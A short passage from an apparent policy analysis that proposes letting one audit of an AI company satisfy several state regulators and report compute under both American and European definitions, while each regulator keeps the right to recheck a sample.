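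Letting one audit satisfy several regulators may save the most money. If California and New York also required audits and no state accepted another's, the company with $600 million in revenue could pay $30 million a year, or 5% of that revenue. Illinois can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and states could agree to do the same for each other. The auditor could also report compute under both the American and European definitions, so that the European Commission could use the same figures. Each regulator should keep the right to recheck a sample of the work, because otherwise one careless audit would mislead all of them.
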